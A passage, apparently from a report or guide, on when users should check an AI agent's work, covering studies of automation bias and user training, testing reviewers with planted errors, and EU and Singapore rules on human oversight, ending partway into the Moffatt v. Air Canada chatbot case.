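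| Share of orders that are wrong | Expected saving from a $5 check, ordinary stock | Expected saving from a $5 check, custom order |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $19.20 (check) | $799 (check) |
| 0.5% | $1.92 (rely) | $80 (check) |
| 0.02% | $0.08 (rely) | $3.20 (rely) |

At an error rate of 0.5%, the manager can reasonably send ordinary orders unread but should read the custom ones. A check that can't detect the likely mistake has a u of zero and isn't worth making. Because the rule is based on averages, it is a poor guide when a single error could bankrupt the company or injure someone.

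The result of the rule also depends on whose costs go into it. An employee who spends the $5 of effort but would get only a tenth of the saving on ordinary stock has no selfish reason to check until 13% of orders are wrong. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show mathematically that a fully rational worker can stop checking for this kind of reason, even when the institution loses by it. A very small difference in checking ability can move a worker from careful checking to none. An employer that finds staff approving everything may therefore need to change their incentives or make checking easier, since telling them about automation bias would change neither.

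### How much to check, and which way to err

The user can also choose how long to spend on a check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search with diminishing returns. In one example, finding an error, if there is one, takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking then saves time on average when more than about 0.85% of jobs contain an error (5 minutes of searching ÷ 590 minutes saved by catching an error).

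Above that threshold, a user who knows the agent's true error rate spends longer checking a worse agent's work, and lets through errors in 0.85% of jobs whatever that rate is. A better agent therefore saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until it is good enough for the user to stop checking. Making errors easier to find, for example by linking each figure to its source, does improve the finished work.

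Under the model, it also seems safer to underestimate the agent's reliability than to overestimate it. At error rates above about 8.5%, a user who thinks the agent is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per job but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. A user who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only seven minutes. The exact figures depend on how quickly checking finds errors, but they support caution when the error rate is uncertain.

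Lijo relates this to an experiment with management consultants. On a task chosen to be just beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it worked faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who didn't. Overtrust would produce this result, but so would a sensible decision not to check much when little was at stake.

### Estimating the error rate

The agent's error rate is the hardest quantity in the rule to estimate, and an impression formed through use can be badly wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong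 persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded people 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%. Someone who never learns about an agent's silent defects is in a similar position to the people without feedback.

Even feedback on an AI's accuracy often leaves people's stated opinions of it unchanged. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people repeatedly saw whether an AI was right and then estimated its future accuracy. In 67.3% of cases the estimate did not change, although some people may have changed their minds too slightly to report it.

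Warnings about a system's limits may help a little. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people without medical training to assess an AI's judgements of 15 skin lesions. Their trust did not become more accurate with experience. Showing them beforehand that a slight blur or rotation could change the AI's judgement made their trust more accurate, but only when they were assessing individual cases.

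A written count of errors is more reliable than an impression. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, a user needs 352 checked jobs in a row without an error. If the checker recognises only 40% of errors, the number rises to about 880. Few people will check that many jobs of one kind, so for most users the count can justify relying on the agent only where mistakes do little harm.

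Users need their own count of how often an agent's work is right, because agents with similar overall accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A user should therefore keep separate counts for different kinds of job, and start again when the developer changes the model.

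## Training users and testing their competence

Training is an obvious remedy for users who rely on an agent too much or too little. It can change what people know about AI, how much they trust it, or whether they find its errors, but it can change one without changing the others. A user may learn that AI models make things up, and trust them less, yet still approve a bill that leaves out the customer's refund. Only finding more of the errors raises u, the share of an agent's errors that the user catches. Many studies of training measure knowledge or trust instead, and nearly all of them concern AI answers and recommendations, so they are more relevant to checking an agent's work than to setting its permissions or stopping it.

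### Trained physicians who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. As they report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received sound recommendations for all six cases. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

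| | Sound recommendations | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover six cases, but the advice differed in only three. If the whole loss came from those three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who saw the wrong advice may have been larger.

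The trial proves that 20 hours of training do not remove automation bias. It can't measure how much the training reduced the bias, because every participant was trained. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. To find out, researchers would have to give sound and flawed advice to both trained and untrained people and compare the losses:

protection from training = loss among untrained users − loss among trained users

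The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Another Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had 60 participants but again included only physicians trained to use LLMs.

### Trained and untrained users compared

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One was a general introduction to ChatGPT. The other, which took 4.3 minutes to read on average, also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. Each student then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

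| | General introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected a right answer | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Over the eight puzzles, students who read the longer text accepted about 0.3 fewer wrong answers on average and rejected about 0.7 more right ones. The first difference could easily be due to chance, but the second was statistically significant. If Puppart and Aru had counted only the accepted wrong answers, the text would have looked modestly successful. A questionnaire would also have made it look successful, because the students who read it reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

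Students found it much easier to reject a wrong answer than to find the correct one. They saw wrong answers 144 times and rejected 69 of them, but solved the puzzle correctly in only 22 of those 69 cases. A user who supervises an agent is in a better position than these students, because someone who can't do the task can still stop the agent or ask a colleague.

Four minutes of reading is very little training, and 36 students are too few to rule out a useful effect. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments, both using simulated AI systems, in which a short text did reduce over-reliance. They suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from simulated systems.

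A longer course with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Some had attended a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory response, checked the response and revised the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

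| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an underspecified prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The pupils who had attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, but they were not significantly better at telling complete prompts from underspecified ones. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop may mainly have helped pupils act on doubts they already had, for example by asking another question.

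The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Nobody knows how long the improvement lasted. Even so, the experiment provides some of the better evidence that training can change what people do, and practice may be why the workshop worked better than a text. The pupils' own ratings of how well they understood and used AI had almost no relation to their scores (a correlation of 0.01).

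### Teaching people where a model fails

A general warning leaves users to guess which answers are wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examined a more specific lesson, which describes the types of question a model tends to get wrong. Twenty people decided whether they would use AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, then took the lesson and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at predicting when the AI would fail.

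The study had no untrained group for comparison, and people may have done better partly because they saw the questions twice. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy at predicting failure fell from 64% to 12% after the lesson, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit them.

An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues found that such lessons did not make people's answers more accurate when they worked with a language model. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may rightly decide not to use the AI and still not know the answer. Their measure therefore captures something accuracy misses, but it does not directly test whether people can find an error in finished work.

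How much a lesson can help depends partly on its coverage:

coverage = errors that fit the patterns in the lesson ÷ all the model's errors

Stringham and colleagues calculated what share of a model's errors on a set of school maths problems fell into patterns, counting a type of problem as a pattern if the model got at least a third of such problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. Lessons about specific weaknesses will probably cover a smaller share of errors as models improve, although both of these models are old and two models don't establish a trend. Such lessons also have to be updated whenever the model changes.

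Simply urging people to distrust AI appears to be counterproductive. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested this with image-classification tasks in which the AI's advice deteriorated over time. According to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from their research centre, TRR 318, calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it.

### What a lesson in prompting did

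Some training is meant to help people get more out of AI rather than catch its errors. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the 2023 experiment mentioned in the previous section, in which management consultants who used AI did worse on a task beyond its abilities. The 758 consultants, all from Boston Consulting Group, had either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively.

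For the task beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and the prompting lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
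| Average rating for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants who had the lesson did about 11 points worse than those who had GPT-4 alone, but the gap could be due to chance. Given the group sizes, its 95% interval runs from about 1 point in the lesson's favour to 22 points against it. The groups that were wrong more often also wrote recommendations that were rated more coherent, which could mislead people who review such work.

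On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, the lesson produced a small but statistically significant improvement in the quality of the work, from 5.7 to 5.9 on a ten-point scale. A lesson in prompting can therefore improve people's performance where the AI is capable without helping them recognise where it isn't. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

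### Studies that measured literacy and trust

Two experiments from 2026 show how much the apparent effect of training depends on which outcome is measured. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game called LLMimic, in which players act as a language model and go through its training, predicting words and choosing between responses. They randomly assigned 274 people to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. An AI then tried to persuade each person to donate to a charity, hand over money for no stated purpose, or choose a particular hotel.

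Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, studied risk warnings for people who seek health information. Some of their 500 participants saw only a standard disclaimer. Others read a series of cards about the risks. Some versions of the cards dealt specifically with health or explained why models make mistakes.

| Study | Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Result |
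|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | AI literacy | Self-report | Higher after the game (55.2 against 51.4 out of 70) |
| Fan and colleagues | Trust in AI | Self-report | Fell by a similar amount in both groups |
| Fan and colleagues | Being persuaded | The person's choice | Odds 42% lower after the game |
| Zhou and colleagues | Trust in AI for health information | Self-report | Fell by 0.45 standard deviations |
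| Zhou and colleagues | Confidence in deciding when to rely on AI | Self-report | Did not rise |

The lower rate of persuasion is the only change in behaviour in the table, and it isn't evidence that people got better at detecting errors. People who had played the game were persuaded less often in every scenario, including the one about giving to a children's charity, which isn't a mistake. The 95% interval for the overall reduction in the odds of being persuaded is also wide, from 4% to 65%.

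In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people who scored well on a short test of AI knowledge felt more confident about when to rely on AI if they had seen the risk cards. Those who scored poorly lost more trust but did not feel better able to decide. The experiment didn't test whether anyone's decisions improved. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues also relied on self-reports, asking people which health questions they intended to put to ChatGPT.

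Knowing about AI may even make people less aware of their own mistakes. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. Employers should therefore be wary of treating course attendance or self-assessments as proof of competence, even if these records help show that they have met a legal duty to support AI literacy.

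### Prompting users to think first

Training helps only if users remember it when they need it. A product can instead prompt people to think at that moment, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) describes two common forms, in which the product either delays the AI's recommendation or asks people to make their own decision before they see it.

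*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) provided well-known early evidence that such prompts can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. Zhou and colleagues, reviewing later work, note that the effects vary between tasks and users.

The wording of a prompt can affect how often reviewers miss errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts on people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. People prompted about assumptions missed errors least often, and people given a "what if" prompt missed them most often. The difference between these two prompts was small, and it was the only significant one. This modestly supports asking an agent to list its assumptions before it starts work.

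Another drawback of forcing people to think is that it interrupts them. *Framing an AI with Values* observes that researchers have mostly tested these methods on decisions with right and wrong answers, and less often in continuous work with an AI tool. Prompts that force thinking could cause the same fatigue as approval requests, so it makes sense to reserve them for irreversible steps.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried directing physicians' attention to the AI recommendations most likely to be wrong. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three models from different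 families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The light may have worked because it told physicians about the particular case, which no general course can do. But the physicians saw the light and the benchmark figure together, so the trial can't separate their effects. A green light could also do harm when all the models miss the same error, as the false ticks did when people checked a web agent's answers. Every physician was trained, so the trial also doesn't show what the training contributed.

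### Practice, feedback and loss of skill

Feedback on real examples is probably the most promising form of training. In the coding study described earlier, people resolved more silent defects after they saw their first results, although practice may explain part of the improvement. Ordinary work rarely provides such feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people often consult AI about things they don't know, and that the consequences of financial or career advice may take a long time to appear.

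A training session can show users when an AI was right and when it was wrong. Before the study reported in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 mammogram readers watched a ten-minute video and reviewed 100 cases that showed the AI's decision, whether the patient had cancer, and where the cancer was. An employer could build a similar set from an agent's past jobs, including the ones that went wrong. The study wasn't designed to test the training, so it doesn't show how well the training worked.

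Users can also lose what they have learned if the agent does all the work, as the colonoscopy study in the previous section suggested. According to AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*, an MIT study followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether headlines and images were genuine. With AI they were 21% more likely to be right, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new images had dropped by 15.3%. The drop could have other causes, such as boredom or harder images. MIT Media Lab suggests that systems that guide people's reasoning may be better for learning than those that just give answers.

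The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing contracts drafted by AI, may lose the ability to notice a strategic omission. It recommends that employers schedule regular work without AI, much as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. Nobody appears to have tested how much unaided work a supervisor of agents needs. One easy way to practice is for the user to do a few jobs alone each week before looking at the agent's version. Comparing the two versions also provides an independent check on the agent.

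### Testing with seeded errors

Seeded errors, like the dangerous commands Anthropic planted in permission prompts, can also test an individual user's competence. In a laboratory study, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) inserted plausible false statements into a model's answers and looked for their influence in participants' final submissions.

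Airports have used the same idea for much longer. Their X-ray machines occasionally add an image of a weapon or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag and record whether the security officer reacts. This is called threat image projection. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of how to keep radar operators and factory inspectors efficient. Britain regulates its use for cabin baggage, and QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the company has supported the programme for more than 20 years. QinetiQ also claims that the images keep officers motivated and vigilant, but as the supplier it has an interest in that claim.

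The method has known weaknesses. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) strongly recommends combining results over many images before judging one person. It also calls for a large library of images representing the items officers have to find, and for allowances for how hard each image is. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) warns that some of the images look artificial, which may undermine the method. An officer could notice the editing without being able to recognize a real threat.

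For an agent's work, these lessons suggest the following procedure.

1. **Collect real errors.** The tester takes mistakes that the agent or a similar one has actually made, so that the seeded errors look natural.
2. **Plant them in copies.** An X-ray image disappears after the test, but a false figure in a live payment file could reach the bank.
3. **Check the clean items.** If an item the tester believes to be sound contains a real error, the user gets a false alarm for a correct answer.
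4. **Ask for the place and the reason.** A user who flags the right document for the wrong reason hasn't found the error.
5. **Show the results promptly.** The test then also serves as training, although the tester will need new items next time.

Finding errors is only one part of user competence, and the same method works for the others.

| Skill | What the tester plants | Sound item for comparison |
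|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | A draft brief that omits an important restriction | A complete brief |
| Setting permissions | A request for access that the job doesn't need | A request for access that it does need |
| Noticing misunderstandings | A plan based on the wrong meaning of a word | A plan based on the right meaning |
| Finding errors | A defect in finished work | Finished work without a defect |

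### Reading the score

Suppose a clerk at the furniture retailer reviews 100 expense claims that an agent has prepared. A tester has planted defects in 20 of them, such as a foreign amount that the agent didn't convert. The clerk flags 12 of the 20 defective claims, a hit rate of 60%, and 8 of the 80 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%.

The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, combines the two rates into a measure of how well a person tells defective items from clean ones:

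d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. The clerk's d′ is therefore about 1.5.

| Reviewer | Defects flagged | Clean claims flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| A more suspicious colleague | 16 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 80% | 25% | 1.5 |
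| Someone who flags at random | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The colleague finds more defects than the clerk only by flagging claims more readily, and is no better at telling defective claims from sound ones. The same calculation can be applied to the Estonian students. If a rejected wrong answer counts as a hit and a rejected right answer as a false alarm, d′ was about 0.7 for those who read the general introduction and 0.4 for those who read the longer text. These figures are rough, since they come from the averages of two small groups, but they suggest that the longer text made students more likely to reject answers in general, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

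In practice, the retailer might prefer the colleague. If 20 of every 1,000 real claims are defective, the clerk can be expected to find 12 of them and raise 98 false alarms, while the colleague finds 16 and raises 245. The colleague therefore raises about 37 more false alarms for each extra defect found. That is not worthwhile for small errors in expenses, but it could be for large payments.

### What twenty defects cannot show

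The clerk's true hit rate may be well above or below 60%. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With 12 hits out of 20, the interval for the clerk's hit rate is about 39% to 78%. With 8 false alarms out of 80, the interval for the false-alarm rate is about 5% to 19%. If an agent makes 20 harmful errors in 1,000 tasks, the clerk might miss about 4 to 12 of them. Even a clerk who scores 20 out of 20 could have a true hit rate of 84%.

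A pass mark doesn't remove the uncertainty. If the retailer requires reviewers to find at least 12 of 20 defects, someone who finds 40% of defects on average passes about 6% of the time, and someone who finds 75% fails about 4% of the time. But someone who finds half of them passes a quarter of the time. The retailer can use the test to identify very weak and very strong reviewers, but it shouldn't rank the people in between. To distinguish reliably between a reviewer who finds 60% of defects and one who finds 75%, it would need to test each of them on about 150 defects.

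The twenty defects also can't represent every kind of mistake. If five of them are unconverted currencies and the clerk misses all five, the clerk's true hit rate for unconverted currencies could still be as high as 43%. The score provides no evidence about kinds of mistakes that the tester didn't plant. The average depends heavily on which defects the tester chooses, as it did in the coding study.

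The test may also overstate the clerk's competence. A fifth of the claims in the test were defective, compared with perhaps 2% in ordinary work, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. People who know they are being tested will probably look harder too. To reduce both problems, the retailer can mix a few planted errors into normal work throughout the year, after telling staff that it will do so.

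### How often to test again

Airport security officers have to be certified at the start and renew their certification regularly, according to CASRA, a Swiss centre for research on security screening. No experiment has established how often to retest people who supervise agents. The colonoscopy doctors' decline appeared within three months and the MIT group's within four weeks, so an annual test could leave a loss of skill undetected for most of a year. Testing every three months is a reasonable starting point, with an earlier test about a month after training to see whether users have retained what they learned.

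Small tests do not reliably detect a decline in one person's performance. If the clerk's true hit rate fell from 60% to 40%, each test would need about 94 defects to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The retailer can collect roughly that many results gradually. If the clerk reviews 100 claims a day and one in 50 contains a planted defect, about 92 results accumulate in nine weeks, which is enough to estimate the hit rate to within ten percentage points.

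A team's average is easier to track. Ten reviewers who find 120 of 200 defects have a combined hit rate of 60%, with an interval of roughly 53% to 67%. The interval assumes that each reviewer receives different defects. If all ten receive the same 20, the result reflects those 20 defects more than the team's ability to find others.

Users should be retested, even if no test is due, when the developer changes the model, the deployer gives the agent wider permissions, or the user moves to a different kind of work. For example, a clerk may have earned a good score by spotting currencies that the old agent failed to convert. A new model may convert every currency correctly but charge the same hotel bill to two trips, and the clerk's old score doesn't measure whether they would catch that mistake.

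## What law and official guidance require

None of the laws described here requires an employer to test whether its staff can find an agent's errors. Legislators mostly regulate the precautions that developers and deployers take, such as training people and including a way to stop the system. Courts become involved after something has gone wrong and often have to decide whether the person who relied on the AI acted reasonably.

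### Duties to act and duties to achieve a result

Lawyers distinguish a duty to act from a duty to achieve a result. Suppose the furniture retailer sends its clerk on a two-hour course about agents, and the clerk then finds only 2 of 20 planted errors. The retailer has probably met a duty to act, which would only require it to take steps to improve the clerk's knowledge. But however good the course was, the retailer may have breached a duty to achieve a result, which would require the clerk to be competent.

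The EU's AI Act has moved towards a duty to act. Its Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies to deployers and to "providers", the Act's term for developers and companies that market an AI system under their own name. DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, quotes the original wording, which required measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on the organisation's behalf. Organisations never had to guarantee that level, but their measures had to aim for it, so an employer whose staff plainly fell short could be expected to explain why.

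The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this wording on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the AI, and whom it will affect. According to the recitals, a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller companies in particular.

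AI literacy is also a looser idea than user competence. The Act's definition, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks, but it doesn't mention finding errors.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that employers don't need certificates, standardised courses or an AI officer to comply. It recommends that they record what training they gave, how long it took and who attended, and that they evaluate the training regularly. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. An employer with complete attendance records could therefore still have trouble defending itself after an accident.

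These duties fall on the organisation. The deployer is the retailer, not the clerk who uses its agent. A freelance programmer is also a deployer, but one with no staff or helpers has nobody to train under Article 4. Someone who uses an agent only for private purposes has no deployer duties under the Act.

### Stricter rules for high-risk systems

The Act requires more when an AI system is "high-risk". High-risk systems include those used for certain purposes in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a high-risk system that ranks job applicants. Most agents are probably not high-risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission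 estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are.

Article 14 tells providers how to design such systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires them to enable the people who oversee a system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
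- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produced;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The last requirement is stricter than it may look, because an agent that stops halfway through rebooking a flight has halted, but not in a safe state. A stop control that fails because the user phrased the command as a sentence would also be hard to defend.

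The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

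Article 26 is closer to a duty to achieve a result, because the chosen person must actually be competent, while Article 4 is about helping people develop their knowledge. Appointing the clerk who found 2 of 20 planted errors would be weak evidence of compliance, even if the clerk had a certificate. But Article 26 doesn't require the overseer to catch every error, and it sets no pass mark.

Article 26 requires overseers to have authority and support as well as training. A clerk who needs a manager's permission to stop the agent lacks authority, and one who has to approve 400 claims in a morning lacks support. IAPP reports that companies often assume that an organisational chart proves they have arranged oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person can do the job. Testing whether the person catches deliberately planted errors would provide better evidence, although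 the Act does not require it.

### Who is responsible for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They also think it assigns the problem to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should be responsible. The provider has to enable people to stay aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions, all of which can affect how readily people defer to a machine.

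Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should require measures that make automation bias less likely, rather than let providers simply display a notice. That seems the better reading, because general warnings have had little effect in experiments. They also want technical standards to refer to current research on the bias, and both providers and deployers to be held accountable.

Under a stricter reading, a provider might, to be safe, design its system to cast doubt on its own output, and people might then overrule it too often. The extra mistakes would harm both the deployer and the people affected by the decisions.

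Enforcement will also be difficult, because one wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias. The reviewer might have made the same mistake without AI, and for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased person would have concluded. Planting known errors for reviewers to catch would solve only part of this problem, because the tester would also need to see how reviewers perform without the AI.

### Which duties already apply

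The 2026 Regulation left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone but delayed both.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | 2 February 2025; in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Providers of systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 |
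| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises organisations not to wait for the later dates, because the necessary procedures take a long time to build.

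Some high-risk systems will stay exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, and it is not obvious when this counts as a significant design change. The Commission must publish guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and these may also explain what "necessary competence" means.

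### Singapore's advice on two kinds of user

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026; version 1.5, May 2026). The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, make people accountable for the agent, apply technical controls, and enable "end-user responsibility". The section on end-user responsibility divides users by their relationship to the agent.

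| | People who interact with an agent | People who build agents into their work |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A customer who asks a company's service agent about a refund | A programmer who uses a coding agent |
| For whom the agent acts | The organisation | The user |
| What the organisation should tell them | That they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and decide, how it uses their data, what they are responsible for, and whom to contact if it malfunctions | The same |
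| What the organisation should teach them | Little beyond this information | When not to use an agent, how to instruct it, how agents commonly fail, how to report a wrong action, and how to do the essential parts of the job without it |

This division makes sense because a programmer can often choose the agent's permissions and inspect its logs, and so has more use for training than a customer, who can do neither. The framework also recommends maintaining people's basic skills so that the business can continue when an agent is unavailable. It notes that agents may take over the entry-level tasks on which new staff normally learn.

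Two companies describe how they apply this advice. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, gives users of its recruitment agents a factsheet that lists what the agents can do, such as reviewing candidates against a job's requirements, and what they can't, such as deciding whom to hire. The payments company Ant International is testing a tool that turns a plain-language request into a step-by-step specification, which the user reads, corrects and confirms before the tool converts it into code. This resembles asking an agent to restate the task, except that the user's confirmation is mandatory. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither company reports whether users made fewer mistakes.

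The framework suggests guarding against automation bias by regularly auditing human oversight and by tracking how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. Override rates, like approval rates, don't show how many errors a reviewer catches.

The framework gives "double-check all information provided by the agent" as an example of a responsibility that an organisation might give its customers. This recommendation could work against customers, who would get little benefit from asking the agent if they had to check everything it said, and may be blamed for its mistakes if they didn't. A Canadian tribunal has considered whether customers have to do this kind of checking.

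### A customer and two lawyers who believed a chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant reductions after travel. Moffatt paid full fare for two flights, applied within the 90 days, and did not get the refund.

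British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligently made, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

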